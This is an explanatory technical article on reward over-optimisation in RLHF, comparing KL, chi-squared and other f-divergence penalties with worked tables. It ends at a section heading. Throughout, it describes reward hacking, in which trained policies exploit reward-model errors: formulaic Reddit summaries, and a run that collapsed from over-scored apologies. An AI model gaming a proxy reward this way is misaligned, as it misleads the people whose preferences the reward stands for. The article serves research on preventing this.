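# How the shape of a divergence penalty affects over-optimisation: KL, chi-squared and other f-divergences

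## Over-optimisation and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to increase the second model's scores. These scores only approximate what people want, so with enough training the language model produces text that scores very well but that nobody would choose. The common safeguard is a penalty on moving away from the model that training began with. This is usually a penalty on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the most popular choice in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

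### From comparisons to a training objective

A language model's *policy* is the probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses written by people. The result is the *reference policy*, π_ref. Labellers then rank several responses to the same prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT, over some 33,000 prompts), and a reward model learns to give higher scores to higher-ranked responses. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts a copy of the reference policy to raise the reward model's score.

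The link between rankings and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / [exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b))]

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response is chosen 50% of the time. The better response is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The fitted function, r̂, is the *proxy reward*. The r in the formula is the *true reward*, which nobody observes.

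Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r̂(x,y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The divergence D is zero when the two policies agree, and the coefficient β sets its price. With KL as the divergence, this amounts to subtracting β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled response, which takes only the two models' log-probabilities for text that the run has already generated.

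Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the KL term. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already given the second reason, which is to keep the policy in the range where the reward is valid.

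### Why the reward model fails where training pushes

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens outside that range by training models to summarise Reddit posts with KL penalties of different strengths and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but as optimisation increased, human preference fell away from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. One heavily optimised policy produced formulaic summaries. Its summary of a post about a colleague who watches films all day begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent repeat the word "stubbornly", the triple question mark and the closing plea for help.

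Comparisons between ordinary summaries barely constrain the score of text like that. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a distribution shift problem. The reward model's parameters are those that best predict preferences on pairs sampled from π_ref. Once the policy has moved away from π_ref, other parameters would generally predict better on its new responses. Even unlimited comparisons from π_ref would not remove this mismatch unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly.

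Training raises the probability of responses that the reward model over-scores and lowers the probability of those it under-scores. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains in terms of regret that a reward model can be accurate on average and still yield a poor policy, because optimisation concentrates on regions where its error is large and positive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until the training run collapsed.

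*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example of the mechanism that fits the Reddit case well. A prompt has three possible responses, and the proxy reward is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious score. The reference probabilities and true rewards below come from that paper. The remaining numbers are illustrative. The spurious score is 1 for the odd formula and 0 otherwise, and training has moved 18 percentage points of probability from the mediocre summary to the odd one.

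| Response | π_ref | True reward | Proxy reward | π | Density ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| Mediocre summary | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Odd formula | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.30 |

On responses from π_ref, the proxy correlates strongly with true reward (0.82) because the odd formula rarely appears. Moving from π_ref to π raises the average proxy reward from 0.454 to 0.504 but lowers the average true reward from 0.743 to 0.707, which is *over-optimisation*. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of "reward hacking" on the same pattern: the proxy correlates with true reward under the starting policy, but optimising it lowers true reward below that policy's level.

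### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

The last two columns of the table hold the quantities on which every penalty here depends. The *density ratio* u is π divided by π_ref for one response, and the *log-ratio* d is its natural logarithm. An *f-divergence* averages some convex function f of the density ratio over responses from π_ref, with f(1) = 0 so that identical policies cost nothing:

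D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ f(u) ], with responses drawn from π_ref

Different choices of f give different divergences, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies the training objective with a general f in place of KL. The values for the three summaries are as follows.

| Divergence | f(u) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL (also "reverse KL") | u ln u | 0.319 |
| Forward KL | −ln u | 0.178 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u ln u − (u+1) ln((u+1)/2)] | 0.053 |
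| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.180 |
| Chi-squared (χ²) | (u − 1)² | 1.686 |
| Mixed chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² + u ln u | 1.162 |

KL divergence is also the average log-ratio under the new policy: 0.49 × 0 + 0.31 × (−0.46) + 0.20 × 2.30, or about 0.32. It is large when the new policy often gives responses that were rare under the reference. Forward KL takes its average under π_ref instead and grows when the new policy drops responses that the reference gave often.

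For chi-squared the sum is 0.49 × 0 + 0.49 × 0.135 + 0.02 × 81, and the odd formula accounts for 1.62 of the total of 1.69. Adding 1 gives 2.69, which is the average density ratio under π. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the *coverage coefficient*. It measures how well data from π_ref cover a policy's responses, and a high value means that the policy often produces responses that are rare in those data.

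### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with KL. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

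The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With s for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

Reinforcement learning: s(a − b ln s)

Best-of-N: s(a − b s)

Best-of-N draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at s = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and at s = a/(2b) for best-of-N. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked at a larger s. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to N = 60,000.

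They attribute the downturn mainly to reward models failing outside their training distribution. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall.

Almost all of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In the one set of runs that varied β, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, whatever the penalty. A larger β made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, which Gao and colleagues describe as "akin to early stopting". The gap between proxy and gold scores was, if anything, wider with a penalty. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and the algorithm they used, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), already restrains each update. The evidence therefore covers only KL, with one algorithm in one environment. KL was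 chosen as the measure of distance largely out of habit, since the explanation given in the discussion under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong post about the work, is mostly that earlier work had used it.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on written grading criteria. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

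Where the peak lies depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that a policy's gain in true reward over the reference cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger K lets the policy be more selective, but M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and the comparisons give no basis for choosing among the rest. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving further from the reference model adds risk without drawing on any more information. With p held near 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 only about doubles this threshold.

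The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and the peak gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, the predicted square root of ln M fitted barely better than ln M itself (R² of 0.992 against 0.990). The experiments imitated KL-penalised training by reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy.

Collecting fresh labels can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b · s · ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work on repeated retraining found slower over-optimisation and diminishing gains.

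Later evidence on the early-stopping result is more mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 and no KL penalty, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case. That agrees with Gao and colleagues. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) obtained more gold reward for a given KL by periodically resetting the reference policy during training than by using either a fixed or a shrinking β. If the penalty only determined the stopping point on a fixed curve of gold reward against KL, resetting would not have increased gold reward at the same KL, so the curve itself seems to depend on how the penalty works.

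There is also a case for repairing the reward instead of changing the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty shrinks the set of reachable policies, but training still maximises the wrong reward within that set. A good enough reward may need little protection from over-optimisation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the gap between reward and truth stayed flat over 25,600 samples when a judge model's scores tracked its actual chance of being right, although the runs were short and used questions with an answer key.

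Most rewards can't be checked against known correct answers, and their errors remain. Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak to contain those errors, and both they and Laidlaw and colleagues propose chi-squared divergence instead. If training moves another 20 percentage points of probability from the mediocre summary to the odd formula, KL divergence grows about 3.2-fold, from 0.32 to 1.03, and chi-squared about 4.4-fold, from 1.69 to 7.51. Because they grow at different rates, no single adjustment of β makes the two penalties agree at both points. Does it matter which function of the log-ratio the penalty uses, or only how large β is?

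## How much each divergence charges for a given log-ratio

Laidlaw and colleagues compare KL and chi-squared by writing both as averages over the policy's own responses, so that each response contributes a penalty g(d) that depends only on its log-ratio d. The choice of divergence matters once some responses have a large log-ratio. While every log-ratio is small, the two penalties differ by little more than a factor of two, and a different β makes up for that. At a log-ratio of 10, where the policy gives a response about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy, the chi-squared penalty is nearly 2,500 times the KL penalty.

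### From f to a charge per response

An f-divergence averages f(u) over responses from π_ref, but training samples its responses from π. A response is u times as likely under π as under π_ref, so moving from one average to the other means dividing f(u) by u. Since u = e^d,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ e^(−d) f(e^d) ], with responses drawn from π

For chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)² and the expression in brackets is e^(−d)(e^d − 1)², which equals e^d + e^(−d) − 2. For KL, f(u) = u ln u and the expression is d, the log-ratio that RLHF code subtracts from the reward.

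When d is used as the penalty, it is negative for any response that the policy gives less often than π_ref did, so these responses reduce the total penalty. A different choice of f removes the negative values without changing the divergence, because we can add c(u − 1) to f for any constant c. The average of u under π_ref is the sum of π_ref × π/π_ref over all responses, which equals the sum of π, or 1, so the added term averages to zero. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, also states the converse, that two functions give the same divergence for every pair of distributions only if they differ by a term of this kind.

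Sason uses this freedom to choose the version of f that is flat at u = 1, which gives

g(d) = e^(−d) f(e^d) − f′(1)(1 − e^(−d))

For a smooth f that is strictly convex at 1, this g is zero when d = 0 and rises in both directions. KL has f′(1) = 1 and chi-squared has f′(1) = 0, so

KL: g(d) = d + e^(−d) − 1

Chi-squared: g(d) = e^d + e^(−d) − 2

Laidlaw and colleagues omit the −1 and the −2 from the two formulas, which therefore give 1 and 2 for identical policies instead of 0, as a divergence should. Constants do not change which policy scores best, so the omission does not affect their argument that the KL penalty grows linearly in d and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

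For the three summaries in the previous section, the KL and chi-squared penalties are 1.40 and 8.1 for the odd formula, 0.12 and 0.21 for the mediocre summary, and both zero for the good one. Averaging these penalties under π gives the same totals as before.

### Responses that become more likely

The same formula gives a charge for every other f-divergence. For forward KL, it is 1 − e^(−d)(1 + d). For total variation, f has a corner at u = 1, so any slope between −½ and ½ can serve as f′(1). Choosing 0, which treats the two directions alike, gives a charge of ½|1 − e^(−d)|.

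| Divergence | d = 1 (u ≈ 2.7) | d = 5 (u ≈ 148) | d = 10 (u ≈ 22,026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.37 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Chi-squared | 1.09 | 146 | 22,024 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.91 | 77 | 11,021 |
| Forward KL | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Total variation | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If β for the chi-squared penalty is lowered until the two penalties are equal at a log-ratio of d = 1, the chi-squared penalty is still about 830 times as large as the KL penalty at d = 10.

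A log-ratio of 10 is not unusual for a whole response, because log-ratios add up over tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A 100-token response reaches d = 10 if the policy makes each token about 10.5% more likely than the reference policy did. The size of a chi-squared penalty therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to tokens or to whole responses. For this response, the token penalties add up to 100 × 0.01, or about 1, while the penalty on the whole response is 22,024. The choice matters less for KL, because the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

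In the last three rows of the table, the penalty levels off as responses become rarer under π_ref. Its upper limit is 1 for forward KL, ½ for total variation, and ½ ln 2 (about 0.35) for Jensen–Shannon. The next table gives the functions and their behaviour at both extremes. Its fourth column is the penalty per unit of probability under π as d grows, and its fifth is the penalty per unit of probability under π_ref as the policy stops giving a response.

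| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Limit as d → ∞ | Limit as u → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (reverse KL) | u ln u | ln u + 1 | none; grows like d | 1 |
| Forward KL | −ln u | −1/u | 1 | none; grows like −d |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u ln u − (u+1) ln((u+1)/2)] | ½ ln(2u/(u+1)) | ½ ln 2 | ½ ln 2 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | ½ | ½ |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | none; grows like e^d | 1 |
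| Mixed chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² + u ln u | u + ln u | none; grows like ½e^d | 1½ |

Published tables use different conventions from this one. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) omits the ½ in Jensen–Shannon, so the limit it gives is ln 2, or about 0.69. It also lists a limit of 0 for forward KL because it uses −ln u; adding u − 1 changes that limit to 1 without changing the divergence. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* writes the mixed penalty with (u − 1)² where Huang and colleagues have ½(u − 1)², so copying β from one paper to the other would double or halve the chi-squared part.

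The fourth column also covers responses that have zero probability under π_ref. If π gives them any probability, the penalty is infinite under KL and chi-squared but finite under the bounded divergences. Exact zeros are rare in language models because, as Go and colleagues note, a standard model gives every possible text some probability, though often a tiny one.

### A one-in-a-million response

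Consider a piece of nonsense that π_ref gives once in a million samples, and a policy that gives it half the time. The policy's other responses keep their proportions to one another, so each becomes half as likely as before. The nonsense has a density ratio of 500,000 and a log-ratio of 13.1. The two divergences are

KL: 0.5 × ln(500,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats

Chi-squared: 10^(−6) × (499,999)² + 0.25 ≈ 250,000

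KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The table below also includes an ordinary response that already had a probability of 0.1 and a response a million times rarer than the nonsense. In every case the policy raises the response's probability to 0.5.

| Divergence | From 0.1 | From 10^(−6) | From 10^(−12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 250,000 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
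| Mixed chi-squared | 1.40 | 125,000 | 1.25 × 10^11 |
| Forward KL | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Making the response a million times rarer adds 6.9 nats to KL and multiplies chi-squared by a million. The bounded divergences barely change. Under forward KL, the penalty for the nonsense response is less than twice that for the ordinary one, and most of it comes from halving the probability of all other responses. Such a penalty hardly distinguishes a move towards good but less common answers from a move into text the reward model has never seen.

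If β is 0.05, the KL penalty for giving the nonsense half the time is 0.31. Doing so raises the average proxy reward by half the gap between the nonsense and a typical response, so this gain outweighs the penalty once the gap exceeds 0.62. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size corresponds to a reward model predicting that people will prefer the nonsense 65% of the time, which is a fairly modest error. With the same β, a gap of 0.07 is enough under forward KL, while chi-squared requires about 25,000.

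Part of that last number reflects only the choice of β. Cutting the chi-squared coefficient to about 1.2 × 10^(−6) would bring the break-even gap down to 0.62 as well. But the penalty for raising the ordinary response from 0.1 to 0.5 would then be about 0.000002, compared with 0.026 under KL, and the policy could rearrange its common responses with almost no penalty. Chi-squared changes the relative size of the penalties for different moves.

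### Responses that become less likely

On the other side of zero the formulas are easy to misread. At d = −10 the KL charge is 22,015 and the chi-squared charge is 22,024, as if both penalties fiercely resisted dropping a response. But g(d) is a charge per sample from π, and the policy now samples this response only e^(−10) times as often as π_ref did. The amount that actually enters the divergence is π × g(d), which works out as follows:

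KL: π_ref × (u ln u − u + 1)

Chi-squared: π_ref × (1 − u)²

Forward KL: π_ref × (−ln u + u − 1)

As u falls from 1 to 0, the first two rise from zero to π_ref and stop there. Dropping a response that π_ref gave 1% of the time therefore adds at most 0.01 to either divergence. The forward KL contribution is already 0.09 at d = −10, reaches 0.19 at d = −20 and has no ceiling. (If the policy gives a response exactly zero probability, it never appears in an average under π, and only the version with f and π_ref counts it correctly.)

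KL and chi-squared still penalise a policy that narrows to a few kinds of answer, which the original KL term was partly meant to prevent. The penalty comes from the responses that remain, since these must become more likely. If the policy keeps only a set of responses that made up 1% of π_ref, in the same relative proportions, each has a density ratio of 100. KL is then ln 100, or about 4.6, and chi-squared is 99. Forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to responses that π_ref can produce.

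The total penalty for dropping a response can be small even when removing its last bit of probability is heavily penalised. The derivative of u ln u falls without limit as u approaches zero, so the smaller the remaining probability, the more penalty its removal adds relative to its size. Huang and colleagues describe this as a barrier because it keeps the best policy from removing any response entirely. The derivative for chi-squared falls only to −2, so chi-squared has no barrier, which is why they add a KL term to it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, sort divergences by the same property: KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon have the barrier, and total variation, like chi-squared, lacks it.

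### When the log-ratios are small

Near d = 0, every smooth f gives approximately the same curve:

g(d) ≈ ½ f″(1) d²

The factor f″(1) is 1 for KL and forward KL, 2 for chi-squared and mixed chi-squared, and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon. At d = 0.1, the KL charge is 0.0048 and the chi-squared charge is 0.0100, close to the predicted ratio of two. Total variation is the exception because it has a corner at d = 0, and its charge is about |d|/2 for small d.

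If a policy has moved only slightly on every response, choosing between smooth divergences amounts to choosing β. Sason's result requires the two distributions to approach each other in this strong sense, which a small KL divergence does not guarantee. If the policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL is about 0.006, which most developers would read as no movement. Chi-squared is about 1.0, some 170 times as large.

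A policy with a small chi-squared divergence must also have a small KL divergence, because e^d is never smaller than 1 + d, which makes the chi-squared penalty at least as large as the KL penalty at every log-ratio d. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with a factor of ½, so they state the same inequality as KL being at most twice chi-squared.

### The price of a little more probability

Training moves a policy in small steps. At each step the relevant quantity is how much the whole divergence rises when one response becomes slightly more likely. Go and colleagues derived this for a related task, bringing a language model close to a chosen target distribution. With π_ref as the target, their result is

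∇D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ f′(u) ∇ln π(y|x) ], with responses drawn from π

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the reward multiplies ∇ln π, as f′(u) does here, so the penalty acts like subtracting β f′(u) from each sampled response's reward. Any constant in f′ drops out because ∇ln π averages to zero under π. Without that constant, f′(u) is d for KL. For chi-squared it is 2(e^d − 1), which for large d is about twice the term that the divergence averages over π, because raising a response's probability makes it appear more often and also increases its term.

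Wang and colleagues include a family, the α-divergences, that runs between the two kinds of KL. Its derivative is

f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α, with α between 0 and 1

The deduction can never exceed 1/α, which is 2 when α is ½ and 10 when α is 0.1. KL is the limit as α goes to 0, where the deduction has no upper bound, and forward KL is α = 1. Setting α to −1, outside the range that Wang and colleagues use, gives u − 1, the derivative for halved chi-squared. KL is therefore the boundary between penalties whose deduction is bounded and penalties whose deduction grows as a power of the density ratio.

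A KL estimate can have the right average but penalise extra probability incorrectly, and this can make training collapse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways of estimating KL from samples. K1 is the log-ratio d, and K3 is d + e^(−d) − 1, the KL penalty derived above, computed for each token. Both have the right average, and K3 is less noisy. Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers were checked by a program. Training was stable when they deducted K1 from the reward, but it collapsed when they deducted K3.

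The reason may lie in the formulas. When the policy almost never gives a response, d is very negative and e^(−d) is huge. If the response does come up, training deducts a large amount from its reward, which makes it rarer still. The e^(−d) term therefore pushes the policy away from π_ref's behaviour, and its exact effect is to increase forward KL. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem in their training reward, which deducts only a multiple of e^d.

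Many implementations place K3 in the loss and differentiate it directly, a practice made popular by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Shah and colleagues found this stable, although its gradient is not that of KL either. They give the gradient for each token as −E[e^(−d) ∇ln π], which is the gradient of forward KL, with f′(u) = −1/u. In a run set up this way with a "KL penalty", the marginal penalty f′(u) therefore levels off as a token's log-ratio grows. Shah and colleagues used answers that a program could check, so their runs measured stability and accuracy, not over-optimisation of a learned reward. The configuration with the correct KL gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

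## Which policy each penalty selects

A policy is optimal when moving a little probability from one response to another would add as much to the penalty as to the proxy reward. For any f, the marginal penalty β f′(u) therefore determines the policy. A response's density ratio u grows exponentially with its proxy reward under KL and linearly under chi-squared. If a response that π_ref gives once in a million samples scores 20β above the rest, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time under KL and about once in 48,000 samples under chi-squared.

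### Solving for the policy

For a single prompt, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the probabilities must sum to 1 and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues handle these two constraints with Lagrange multipliers: a constant λ for the sum, and a separate μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

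r̂(y) − β f′(u) − λ + μ(y) = 0

The multiplier μ(y) can differ from zero only for a response whose probability is exactly zero. If every response keeps some probability, μ(y) disappears and

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r̂(y) − λ)/β )

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′, which maps a marginal penalty to the density ratio at which it occurs. The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, so its value differs from prompt to prompt. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* points out that adding 5 to every reward for a prompt adds 5 to λ and doesn't change the policy. This matters because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards. Wang and colleagues also give an earlier version of the formula, with the constant as a factor 1/Z outside the inverse, but it is correct only for KL.

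The formula needs f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, which is the barrier property from the previous section. With a barrier, some positive density ratio satisfies the equation however low the reward. Chi-squared has no barrier, so a response with a reward below λ + β f′(0) would need a negative density ratio. Its probability becomes zero instead, and μ(y) takes the value that balances the equation. The problem still has a solution, but the reward can no longer be worked out from the policy, because a zero probability shows only that the reward was below the cut-off. This is a difficulty for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

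### Exponential and linear reweighting

For KL, the formula gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra β of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by e, or about 2.7.

For chi-squared, it is convenient to use the halved version, ½(u − 1)², because it matches KL for small changes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives the exact solution as

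π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/β)

where c is the cut-off below which a response gets no probability. Each extra β of reward now adds 1 to the density ratio. If no response falls below the cut-off, c is the average proxy reward under π_ref minus β. Otherwise we can find c by removing the lowest-scoring responses one at a time and recomputing it until everything left is above it.

Take the three summaries from the first section, with proxy rewards of 0.54 (good), 0.36 (mediocre) and 0.64 (the odd formula), and β = 0.05. Keeping all three gives a cut-off of 0.454 − 0.05 = 0.404. The mediocre summary is below it and drops out. With only the other two, the cut-off is

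c = (0.49 × 0.54 + 0.02 × 0.64 − 0.05)/0.51 ≈ 0.446

and the policy gives the good summary 92% of the time and the odd formula 8%. The table compares this with KL at three values of β. The average true reward under π_ref was 0.743.

| β | Odd formula, KL | Odd formula, halved chi-squared | True reward, KL | True reward, halved chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
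| 0.05 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 0.780 | 0.861 |
| 0.02 | 0.858 | 0.135 | 0.471 | 0.832 |

A small β is still unsafe with the chi-squared penalty, whose policy also gives the odd formula every time once β falls below 0.002. In general, the top-scoring response receives all the probability once its score exceeds the next best by more than β divided by its reference probability. Huang and colleagues note that both penalties select the response with the highest proxy reward as β approaches zero, and return π_ref as β grows without limit.

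The mixed chi-squared penalty has f′(u) = u + ln u. With s for (r̂ − λ)/β, the density ratio must satisfy u + ln u = s, which is the same as u e^u = e^s. The solution is

u = W(e^s)

where W is the Lambert W function, defined as the inverse of x e^x. When s is at least 1, u lies between s/2 and s, so high rewards get roughly linear treatment. When s is very negative, u is close to e^s, as it would be under KL. At s = 10 the density ratio is 7.9, and at s = −5 it is 0.0067. Low-scoring responses become rare without disappearing, and the original formula applies to all of them.

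### Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation

Forward KL has f′(u) = −1/u, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) · β/(λ − r̂(y))

with λ above the highest reward. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had used the same penalty to describe how often a tree search visits each action. As a response's reward approaches λ, its density ratio grows without limit. At the other end, low-scoring responses lose probability only in proportion to 1/(λ − r̂), much more slowly than under KL.

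*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two penalties by finding the reward that would make KL training select the forward KL policy. That reward is −β ln(λ − r̂), plus a constant. It rises with r̂ at an increasing rate, so it stretches the gaps between the highest scores. Forward KL is therefore a poor choice if the reward model's worst errors are among its highest scores.

Jensen–Shannon also has a bounded marginal penalty, and its density ratio, 1/(2e^(−2s) − 1), grows without limit as s approaches ½ ln 2.

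Under total variation, f′ takes only two values and has no inverse, but the optimal policy is easy to find directly. Taking probability away from a response adds β/2 per unit to the penalty, and giving it to the highest-scoring response adds another β/2. Moving a unit of probability therefore adds β, however much has already moved. The optimal policy moves all the probability from responses that score more than β below the highest-scoring one to that response, and leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. The reference probability of the highest-scoring response does not affect this, so a string of nonsense that π_ref would produce once in a trillion samples receives all the probability if it scores more than β above every other response.

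### A hard cap on the density ratio

The α-divergences from the previous section put several of these results into one formula:

u = (1 − α s)^(−1/α)

It gives forward KL at α = 1, KL in the limit as α goes to 0, and halved chi-squared at α = −1 (with negative values of 1 − α s replaced by zero). At α = −k, the density ratio grows only as the k-th root of a large reward advantage. As k grows, and β shrinks with it so that the policy still moves, the reweighting approaches a step function, with density ratios equal to zero below some threshold and to a fixed cap above it.

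That limiting policy is a *quantilizer*. A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the best 1% of responses, each of which becomes 100 times as likely as under π_ref. At q = 1 the policy is π_ref, and as q goes to zero it becomes a pure maximiser. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for software agents with an incomplete utility function. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

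Because no density ratio exceeds 1/q, the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times its expected value under π_ref. This holds even for costs nobody has thought of or measured. The cap is also necessary for this guarantee, because a cost incurred only by a response with a density ratio above 1/q would violate the bound. Among policies that satisfy the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, since it raises the density ratio to 1/q for the responses with the highest proxy reward and gives the rest zero probability.

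The guarantee is useful only if π_ref rarely does anything very harmful and the cap applies to the density ratio of whole responses, since small per-token ratios multiply into large ones.

### How large the density ratio can become

The other penalties have no built-in cap, but a limited range of rewards may imply one. Suppose the highest and lowest proxy rewards differ by R_max. Density ratios average to 1 under π_ref, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. No other response can be more than R_max above it in reward, and the equation for the optimal policy then requires

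f′(u) ≤ f′(1) + R_max/β

Solving for u gives the limits in the table. "None" means that the only remaining limit is that π(y) cannot exceed 1.

| Penalty | Density ratio, with s = (r̂ − λ)/β | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL | e^(s − 1) | e^(R_max/β) |
| Halved chi-squared | max(0, 1 + s) | 1 + R_max/β |
| Mixed chi-squared | W(e^s) | 1 + R_max/β |
| Forward KL | −1/s | 1/(1 − R_max/β), or none once R_max ≥ β |
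| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(2e^(−2s) − 1) | 1/(2e^(−2R_max/β) − 1), or none once R_max ≥ 0.35β |
| Total variation | no single formula | 1 if R_max < β, otherwise none |
| Quantilizer | 0 or 1/q | 1/q |

Huang and colleagues prove the limits for KL and the mixed penalty up to constant factors and show that the mixed limit cannot be improved in general. They also give a lower limit of order exp(−R_max/β) for both. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the upper limit is about 485 million for KL and 21 for the mixed penalty.

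### A flawed response and a good one

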